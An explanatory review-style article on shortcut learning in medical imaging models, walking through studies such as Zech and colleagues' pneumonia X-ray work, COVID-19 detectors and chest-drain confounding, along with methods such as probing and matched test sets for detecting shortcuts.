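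Small external test sets can also overstate a model's performance. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the report of a chest X-ray competition, every entry scored higher on external X-rays from the NIH than on internal ones from a Spanish dataset. But the external set had only 79 images and a very different mix of findings, so the organizers warn against concluding that external tests are easier.

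The five comparisons are all made within rows of the table, so the test patients change as well as whether the model is tested at its own hospital. Comparing models within a column keeps the test patients the same. At Mount Sinai, the local model beat the NIH model by 0.107, about twice the NIH model's loss of 0.055 in the study's row comparison. At the NIH, the local model beat the Mount Sinai model by only 0.033, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the Mount Sinai model's loss of 0.085 therefore seems to come from the NIH test being harder, since even the NIH's own model reached only 0.750 there. The NIH model may also have been weak, because with 70% of patients used for training, it learned from roughly 950 X-rays with pneumonia labels, against about 10,000 for the Mount Sinai model.

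In a 2018 essay, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech wrote that the single-hospital models did generalize, though in two of four cases they did significantly worse than at their own hospital. Mount Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems*, said more bluntly that the networks had "cheated". It also quotes the senior author, Eric Oermann, as saying that such models "can generalize well, but this cannot be taken for granted".

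### How the joint model reached 0.931

The joint model's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. A pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC on either part because the AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients, and pooling creates pairs from different hospitals. When the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, a model can rank the pair correctly just by recognizing the hospitals.

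After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a test of how well the hospital alone could predict pneumonia. They ignored the image and scored each X-ray with its hospital's average pneumonia rate, so every Mount Sinai X-ray got the same high score and every NIH X-ray got the same low one.

The AUC of this rule follows from two numbers. Let *t* be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and *f* the share of pneumonia-free X-rays that come from there. These are the true positive rate and the false positive rate of flagging everyone at Mount Sinai. Now draw one sick and one healthy patient at random. The rule ranks them correctly if the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which has probability *t*(1 − *f*). If both come from the same hospital, their scores tie, and a tie counts as half. In the remaining case the rule is wrong.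 So

$$\text{AUC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + t - f)$$

At a prevalence of 34.2%, the 8,388 Mount Sinai test X-rays include about 2,869 with pneumonia and 5,519 without. At 1.2%, the 22,062 from the NIH include about 265 with and 21,797 without. That gives

$$t = \frac{2869}{3134} \approx 0.915, \qquad f = \frac{5519}{27316} \approx 0.202, \qquad \text{AUC} \approx 0.857$$

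The study reports 0.861, with an interval from 0.855 to 0.866. This differs slightly from the formula's result, probably because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test set than in the full data. The paper's accuracy figures imply a rate of about 36% in that test set, which would bring the formula's result to 0.860.

A rule based only on which hospital a patient attended therefore gets a higher AUC on the pooled test set than the Mount Sinai model gets in its own hospital. Flagging every patient at Mount Sinai and none at the NIH gives a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%, but it doesn't help a doctor at either hospital because every patient there gets the same result.

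The same numbers help to explain the 0.931. They divide the pairs in the pooled test set as follows:

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Hospital-only rule | Joint model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | Always right | Not reported |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | Tie | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | Tie | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Always wrong | Not reported |

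A program could rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray and use the joint model's ranking only within each hospital. Its AUC would be about 0.730 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733, or 0.93, almost exactly the same as the joint model's.

This doesn't prove that the joint model worked that way, because Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, and a model could rank many of the mixed pairs correctly from signs of disease in the lungs. The Mount Sinai model was trained without any NIH X-rays, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled set, higher than at either hospital alone. By the arithmetic above, it ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly, compared with 98% for the joint model. Learning to tell the two hospitals apart most plausibly helped the joint model with those additional pairs.

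Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues had already described the underlying problem in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014). They distinguish pairs of patients within a center from pairs across centers, and argue that within-center pairs matter more when a model supports decisions within a center, since doctors there choose among their own patients. In their example, a model predicting death after brain injury had an overall AUC of 0.80 across 35 European centers but averaged 0.77 within them.

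Applying this advice to the joint model gives an average AUC of between 0.75 and 0.80 within the two development hospitals, depending on how they are weighted. That is lower than its AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, so the generalization gap of 0.116, one of the three significant drops, disappears. The joint model also had the highest AUC of the three models at Indiana, although Indiana had too few cases (39) to be sure of the ranking. The 0.116 gap is good evidence that the joint model's internal score was inflated, but very weak evidence that pooling made the model worse.

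### Setting the prevalence by design

Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in many ways besides prevalence, so the natural data couldn't show whether the difference in prevalence led the joint model to use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The team trained a new network on each cohort and tested it on unseen patients from the same cohort and on Indiana's X-rays.

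The formula above gives the values in the hospital-only rule column, assuming each internal test set had the same make-up as its cohort.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
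| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The network's internal AUC rose as the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates widened, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. When the rates were equal, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict its label, and the network's internal AUC was almost the same as its AUC at Indiana.

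The evidence that unequal pneumonia rates made the model perform worse at other hospitals is weaker. All four unbalanced networks scored lower at Indiana than the balanced one, by 0.029 to 0.091, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily and all the estimates depend on the same 39 cases. Zech and colleagues report significant differences between internal and Indiana performance, but these are due more to the rise in internal scores than to the fall at Indiana.

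The cohorts differed in where their pneumonia cases came from as well as in prevalence. Mount Sinai, which had sicker inpatients and looser labels, supplied 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients in the most extreme cohort and 500 in the balanced one. This difference in training examples could explain part of the drop when most cases came from Mount Sinai. It is a less plausible explanation for the drop when most cases came from the NIH, whose prevalence and labeling were closer to Indiana's.

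Later work looked at many more pairs of hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public chest X-ray datasets, including the NIH's, and nine labels. They compared networks trained on one dataset with networks trained on two, and tested both kinds on the same two datasets. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across four groups, the sick and the healthy patients of each hospital, so that a network could not score well if it did badly on one group. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy, even though the test included patients from that hospital. Pneumonia detection was among the tasks that worsened most, while detection of enlarged hearts, which are easier to see, almost always improved.

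Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from one dataset until the disease was equally common in both, much as in the balanced cohort. This improved 45 of the 47 bad cases, but the balanced pair beat training on a single hospital in only 33. Their measure, worst-group accuracy, depends on a threshold and was typically 16% for pneumonia, so some of the changes may reflect scores that rose or fell together rather than a poorer ranking. Still, the joint model's higher AUC at Indiana is not a reason to expect that pooling data will always help.

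### Recognizing the hospital and the department

After seeing the pneumonia results, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 unseen images from the NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

Hospitals use different metal tokens to mark the patient's left or right side in the corner of an X-ray, so the token was one clue to where an image came from, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. The team divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and measured how strongly each region indicated a particular hospital. In 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave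 such traces throughout an image. Compton and colleagues later found that a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the center of an X-ray was enough to tell two pairs of datasets apart with 99.6% accuracy.

Another network learned to tell which department within Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray. It was right for all 5,805 inpatient images and all 449 emergency department images. When the researchers later looked through the images by hand, they found that the two groups were easy to tell apart because the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and inverted colors, so that air looked white.

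At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained and used only there could also gain from recognizing the source of an image. The department alone would help very little. If those rates apply to individual X-rays, a rule based only on the department would have an AUC of about 0.51, because nearly all the portable images came from the wards. Knowing whether the scanner was portable would help more. By the same arithmetic, about 40% of these portable X-rays had a pneumonia label, against about 17% of Mount Sinai's other X-rays, most of which came from fixed machines. A rule that separated only those two groups would have an AUC of about 0.60.

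These classifiers show that the images contain the information, but not that a pneumonia model uses it, because the team trained the classifiers specifically to find it. The best evidence that the pneumonia models use it comes from the engineered cohorts, and Zech's essay adds some individual examples. In one, an NIH X-ray with signs of pneumonia got a predicted risk of 5%, which was a good prediction because it was higher than 97.5% of the dataset. But a heat map of the regions that affected the score showed that two of the most suspicious parts of the right lung had lowered it, and the bottom edge of the image had raised it most. These examples can't show how often this happens, because Zech chose them by hand and heat maps are inexact, according to the published study.

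A recent experiment suggests that hospital information in a network doesn't always limit its performance. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) pretrained a network on unlabeled X-rays from the NIH and Stanford, then trained it to detect pneumonia using NIH labels. The pretraining raised its AUC on a separately labeled pneumonia dataset from 0.67 to 0.78, although a simple classifier could still identify the hospital from the network's internal features with 99% accuracy. When they trained the network to suppress that information, the classifier's accuracy fell to 85%, but the pneumonia AUC did not reliably improve, averaging 0.72 and varying widely between runs.

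### Labels and thresholds

The three hospital systems' different labels complicate every comparison between them. In the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech and colleagues compare their software's labels with their own hand labels for 122 Mount Sinai reports. The software found 34 of the 41 reports that mentioned pneumonia and correctly labeled 74 of the other 81 as negative, so about one label in nine was wrong. Errors like these lower the measured AUC of any model tested at Mount Sinai. They can't by themselves explain the NIH model's AUC of 0.695 there, since the local model reached 0.802 on the same labels.

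A difference in label definitions is harder to rule out. The NIH model was trained on stricter labels than those used to test it at Mount Sinai, which could have lowered its AUC there even if it detected pneumonia equally well at both hospitals.

The choice of thresholds, however, made the models look better than they would in use. Zech and colleagues imagined a screening program that must catch 95% of cases, and they set a new threshold on each test set to achieve this. The study's sensitivities are therefore all close to 95%, and don't show whether a threshold from one hospital would work at another. A hospital that installs a model can't set a threshold this way until it has collected and labeled its own cases.

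Even with this advantage, the models would have made poor screening tools. The joint model had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, yet it flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia along with 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases. Its positive predictive value was 1.3%, barely above the 1.0% of all Indiana X-rays that showed pneumonia.

The calibration results suggest that a threshold chosen at one hospital would have performed differently at another. Calibration slopes ranged from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. The size of these slopes suggests that they relate observed frequency directly to predicted risk, without the logit transformation used in the usual calibration slope. If so, when the Mount Sinai model's predicted risk rose by 20 percentage points, the actual frequency of pneumonia at the NIH rose by about one percentage point.

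In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) did apply the same thresholds to external data. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public datasets and chose the thresholds on the development data. One network was a DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the network in the 2018 study. Trained on NIH data, it had an average specificity of 88% across six labels in the internal test. With the same thresholds, specificity fell to 34% on X-rays from Stanford, 18% on those from a Boston hospital and 0.5% on those from Spain. The network's AUC on the Spanish data was still 0.72, so it could rank patients to some extent, but its thresholds flagged almost everyone.

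## How does a shortcut differ from a learned disease pattern?

A network that detects pneumonia can use anything in the image that helps predict the label, from a white patch in the lung to the style of the marker that a hospital puts on its images. The white patch is a disease pattern because pneumonia causes it, whereas the marker's style is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being caused by pneumonia. Many other features are harder to classify, partly because researchers use "shortcut" in different senses.

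### Three criteria

One criterion is whether the disease directly causes the image feature. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech calls such features "findings"; an example is the dark line between two pieces of a broken bone. Under this criterion, any other feature that predicts the label is a shortcut. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung may have a chest drain, which is a shortcut because the disease causes it only indirectly, through a doctor's decision to insert it. If nobody had noticed the illness, the X-ray would still show the collapsed lung but not the drain.

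Another criterion is whether the feature still works on new kinds of data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail when the distribution changes. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Either position or shape was enough to classify the training pictures, and nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended feature. The network learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

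The remaining criterion is whether the feature is useful for the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is. The same feature can therefore be a shortcut for one task and relevant to another. For a doctor, a feature is useful if it adds to what she already knows about the patient.

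The criteria agree about the white patch and the hospital's marker but not about much in between.

| Feature | Directly caused by the disease? | Predictive at other hospitals? | Useful to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch in the lung | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Hospital's marker | No | No | No |
| Chest drain | No | Usually | No, someone has already treated the patient |
| Portable scanner | No | Usually | No, the staff already know the patient is bedridden |
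| Patient's age | No | Varies | Sometimes, but the doctor usually knows it |

The causal criterion is the best definition because a radiologist can apply it without knowing what happens at other hospitals. It leaves open whether a shortcut will work elsewhere and whether it helps anyone. The definition suits models that are supposed to recognize a disease in an image, but not models that predict future illness, which may properly use causes of disease. For example, age is not a shortcut in the heart attack model described earlier, because it is one of the model's stated predictors.

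### Why training favors the easiest feature

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the network's scores are from the labels. For an image labeled as pneumonia, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's score. The size of this loss's slope with respect to the logit, 1 − *p*, determines how strongly training pushes the score up. It is 0.5 at a score of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the hospital's marker has already brought the score to 0.99, so further training on that image does little to teach the network what pneumonia looks like. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

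Which feature the network finds first depends on more than how well each one predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two features, a core feature *z<sub>c</sub>* and a shortcut *z<sub>s</sub>*, and mixed them into an input of 100 numbers:

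$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>c</sub>* are random directions, and α<sub>s</sub> and α<sub>c</sub> set how strongly the shortcut and the core feature appear in the input. Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut more available without making it more accurate. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut 85%. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks, while linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased.

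The team found the same tendency using simple pictures of a colored circle and a colored square. An image network relied more on the circle when it was larger, even if its color predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

These experiments are artificial, but they suggest why pneumonia detection is vulnerable to shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that signs of which hospital took an X-ray can cover most of the image, while early pneumonia may be one faint patch. Zech's essay also reports that, in heat maps, the network seemed to rely on irrelevant regions more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

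### A drain in an already treated lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air escaping into the chest cavity around it. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet that Zech had built and published. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labeled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

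The model's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The overall AUC looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain. The model was therefore less accurate on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless.

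The drain probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better results on images with drains partly because there were more of them and their labels were more reliable. The paper also doesn't specify which pneumothorax-free images served as the comparison for each group, and a drain can help separate sick patients from healthy ones only if most of the healthy ones don't have one. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) provides some more direct evidence, with heat maps of a network's early layers that highlighted chest drains and other irrelevant objects in NIH X-rays.

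A chest drain is a shortcut by the causal criterion and useless for finding untreated cases, but it would probably meet the stability criterion. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) with drains, so a model that relies on them could do well in an external test. The model could even be useful for another purpose, such as searching an archive for past cases.

Not every model has this weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray model on subgroups that included patients with and without drains. The model's overall AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and no subgroup's AUC was more than 0.05 lower, the margin the team considered clinically important.

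### Portable scanners and age

In a heat map described in Zech's essay, a patient's enlarged heart raised the predicted risk, but so did the word "PORTABLE" at the edge of the image. For another patient with an enlarged heart, the marker from a fixed machine lowered the predicted risk. Zech points out that hospitals consistently use portable scanners for bedridden patients, so the association between portable scanners and disease should hold at new hospitals.

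A shortcut that works at other hospitals still doesn't help the doctor, who ordered the X-ray to find out what was happening inside the patient's chest. At Mount Sinai, a rule based only on whether the scanner was portable would have had an AUC of about 0.60 for pneumonia, by the arithmetic in the previous section. The rule would do equally well at another hospital with similar patients and habits, so its generalization gap would be zero even though it uses no information about the lungs.

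Age raises a similar problem. In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, the computer scientist Alex DeGrave imagines a COVID-19 model that detects from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and predicts a higher risk as a result. DeGrave calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the prediction to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age may therefore count it twice.

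### Useful information outside the lesion

Many shortcuts lie outside the diseased area, but training a network to ignore the rest of the image can lower its performance on new hospitals and patients. In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) tested two such techniques for pneumothorax, both using outlines of the abnormal area. On four sets of X-rays from other hospitals or older patients, one technique lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 compared with ordinary training, and the other by 0.015. The first also lowered performance on internal data, so some of its loss reflects a worse model overall.

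The team then checked where an expert had looked while labeling the images, consulted a radiologist, and widened the permitted area to the outer parts of both lungs. This raised the average AUC of the worse technique by 0.063. With about seven times as many images for training and tuning, the two techniques beat ordinary training by an average of 0.014.

A feature outside the outlined lesion therefore isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the surrounding lung can contain real evidence of disease. But chest drains often run through the same area, so part of the improvement could come from a shortcut that works at every hospital.

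### COVID-19 detectors and their datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. They had few positive images, so they often took these from one source and the negative images from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt this kind of model to find out what it had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

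They put together two datasets. Dataset I combined 112,120 NIH X-rays, all taken before the pandemic, with 408 from an online collection of images from scientific papers and other web sources. Of those 408, 312 showed patients with COVID-19. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test. Its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays came from the same region of Spain and were published by the same research team, but all the positives still came from one collection and all the negatives from another.

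The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both. In the last column, an AUC of 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve, counts as zero performance.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Share of performance above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

Simpler networks didn't close the gap. Nor did training the network to detect only COVID-19 instead of 15 findings at once.

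A difference in labels could also have caused the drop. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabeled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. For networks trained on Dataset II, the internal AUC became 0.973 and the external AUC 0.74. The gap shrank from about 0.30 to 0.23, but this change could be due to chance variation between training runs, so the difference in labels may explain only a little of the drop.

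The team next used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19.

To search more broadly for the features the detectors used, the team trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked like the positive collection, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added, removed or changed markers and altered the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably classified the altered images as their new class, so the changes included most of the features the detectors were using.

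Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the markers that label left and right between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive image's marker raised the negative patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. Only about four of the random patches raised it more. The positive patient's probability fell from 99.995% to 98.7%, which is still a confident prediction of COVID-19. Moving another negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%.

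These edits are the best evidence in the study because they changed the supposed shortcut and left the lungs unchanged. They don't show how much of the overall AUC came from markers or shoulders. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that two less visible features, contrast and sharpness, can also act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. Both depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings.

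### Shortcuts that work at the external site

Some of the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the X-ray projection, which is AP if the beam passed through the chest from front to back and PA if it passed from back to front. AP images are common among sicker patients. In external tests, these networks had AUCs of at least 0.949. A COVID-19 model could therefore use either cue at a new hospital, and the cue would improve its performance if it was linked to the disease in the same way there.

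The study's description of its data makes it possible to check whether the links were the same.

| | Dataset I: NIH, no COVID-19 | Dataset I: online, mostly COVID-19 | Dataset II: no COVID-19 | Dataset II: COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| AP images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

In both datasets, the share of women was about eight percentage points lower in the COVID-19 collection, so sex is a shortcut that transfers between them. It is a weak one, because flagging every man as COVID-19 positive would give an AUC of only about 0.54 in either dataset. AP images were less common in the COVID-19 collection of Dataset I but far more common in that of Dataset II, and the age difference also reversed. A model that learned to rely on projection or age in one dataset would therefore be misled in the other, even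 if it recognized the feature correctly. Shoulder position differed in the same direction in both datasets, and the models did use it.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, since about half of that performance disappeared on external data and transferable shortcuts probably account for some of the rest, but the researchers didn't measure how much.

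A good result at an external hospital therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognize the disease. The model may have learned to recognize drains, bedridden patients or men instead. Such a model generalizes in the sense that it keeps its performance, but it may miss the disease in patients without the cue, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax, who don't have a drain yet.

A poor external result doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. A model that has learned only what white patches in the lung look like can still do worse at a hospital with fainter cases, a different labeling rule or a scanner that changes how the patches look. This is an exception to what DeGrave and colleagues write that they would expect, which is that a model using genuine signs of disease generalizes well. The drop in AUC gave the team a reason to look for shortcuts, and the edited images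 then showed that the models were using them.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

More recent medical models often learn from images and text together, using much larger collections than the 2018 networks. One family uses a method called CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to give similar outputs for an image and a matching description. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* that earlier research found six CLIP-based models performed better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. They studied one of the six, MedCLIP, by keeping its image network fixed and training simple classifiers on its internal features to detect pneumothorax in NIH X-rays.

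MedCLIP's AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller difference than in the older CheXNet copy. Two problems also weaken the evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains. The team split the pneumothorax-free images by drain too, so either every image in a group had a drain or none did, and drains couldn't help the model rank them. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had labeled the pneumothorax-free images, and of five that the researchers inspected, three marked as having no drain did have one.

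The evidence is more convincing for large multimodal models, which accept images and text and answer in text. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenFlamingo models whether a skin lesion was benign or malignant and measured how the answer responded to thousands of visual concepts represented inside the model. Two of the most influential concepts, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin), corresponded to blue and purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with this ink before a biopsy, so the ink reflects a doctor's suspicion, much as a chest drain reflects a doctor's diagnosis.

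The researchers then drew ink marks on generated pictures of skin, which raised the predicted probability of cancer for both lighter and darker skin. When the prompt also included example cases with answers, the marks raised the probability only for darker skin. A model's reliance on a shortcut can change with the prompt, even though its weights stay the same.

In a smaller experiment with chest X-rays, a concept labeled "wiring" was among the strongest influences on whether the model called an image abnormal. The concept matched pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are more common in patients whom doctors already consider ill. The team didn't edit these images, so the evidence for this shortcut is weaker than the evidence for the ink. The OpenFlamingo models are also small, with three or four billion parameters, and date from 2023. The method requires access to a model's internals,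 so the researchers couldn't apply it directly to commercial models available only through an online interface.

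## How can one test whether a model relies on shortcuts?

An ordinary internal test cannot expose a shortcut, because a marker that predicts the label in the training images usually predicts it in the test images too, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. The results of an external test are ambiguous, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals and performance can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Researchers have devised tests that look for shortcuts directly, but most require the tester to suspect a particular cue, such as the scanner or a chest drain, and to know which images have it.

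### Predicting the hospital or scanner

The simplest test is to train a second classifier to predict which hospital or scanner an image came from. Its input can be the image itself, as in Zech and colleagues' nearly perfect hospital classifier, or the disease model's features, which are the numbers the network computes from an image before its score. A classifier trained on features is called a probe. The tester trains the probe, which is usually very simple, without changing the disease model.

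Probes can usually identify the scanner from a model's features. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) describes probes of 11 networks that turn images of blood cells into features. The probes told four scanners apart with an average accuracy of 99%, compared with 25% for guessing, even among white blood cells of a single type. Using one cell type prevents a probe from identifying the scanner by the cell types that were common at that scanner's hospital.

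Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, found that even a network that has learned nothing can produce this result. Rahbar probed brain MRI networks with scans of 546 people from six sites and scored the probes by

$$d = \frac{B - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

where *B* is the share of scans the probe gets right, averaged over the sites, and *K* is the number of sites. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors. A network trained on about 41,000 brain scans gave a score of 0.948, and the same network with random weights gave 0.956. Rahbar then left out the network altogether and shrank the scans of 331 people to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks. A probe of those raw values still scored 0.95. The site was obvious from the scans, so the probe's success revealed nothing about what training had taught the network. Rahbar recommends running every probe on an untrained copy of the network and on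 the raw images as well.

A network can also contain information about a cue without using it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In one training set, 99.5% of the images with an effusion showed women and 99.5% of those without showed men. The other had equal numbers of women with an effusion, women without, men with and men without. Probes could predict the patient's sex from both networks about equally well, with AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909. But on balanced test data, the network trained on the skewed set was far less accurate for its worst group.

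A probe that fails to find a cue is more informative than one that succeeds, because a model can't use a cue that its features don't contain. But a simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

### Matching the test patients

If a model relies on which scanner took an image, its AUC should fall in a test set where the scanner no longer predicts the disease. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays with a hip fracture and 200 of 1,000 without one come from scanner A, and the rest come from scanner B. A rule that gives every image from scanner A a higher score has an AUC of ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.80, by the formula used earlier for the hospital-only rule. If the tester keeps all the X-rays with a fracture but only 100 without one, 80 from scanner A and 20 from scanner B, the rule's AUC drops to ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.50, while the AUC of a model that recognizes broken bones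 should fall little.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used this method on a model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The model's AUC on the full test set was 0.78. The team kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose about as many without fractures, matching the two groups on more and more variables.

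| How the team chose the fracture-free X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Matched also on hospital process variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |

When cases with and without fracture were matched on all the variables, the model did no better than guessing. The hospital process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. Probes had already shown that the images contained such information, including the exact scanner (AUC 1.00), and matching provided the evidence that the model was using it.

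Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the model's score with the patient's details, unaware that the score already reflects some of them. The patient's details alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Adding the score as if it were independent evidence raised the AUC to 0.84, while a model trained on the image and the details together reached 0.86. Double counting therefore reduced the benefit of adding the score but did not eliminate it.

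### Does matching remove real signal?

Matching can make a test harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, a doctor may mark an X-ray order as urgent because the patient's leg looks broken. Patients with urgent orders but no fracture are then likely to have other injuries, and their X-rays may be harder to tell from fractures than an average patient's. Even a model that looked only at the bone could therefore have a lower AUC after matching. This might explain part of the drop from 0.67 to 0.52 when the team also matched on urgency and the other hospital process variables.

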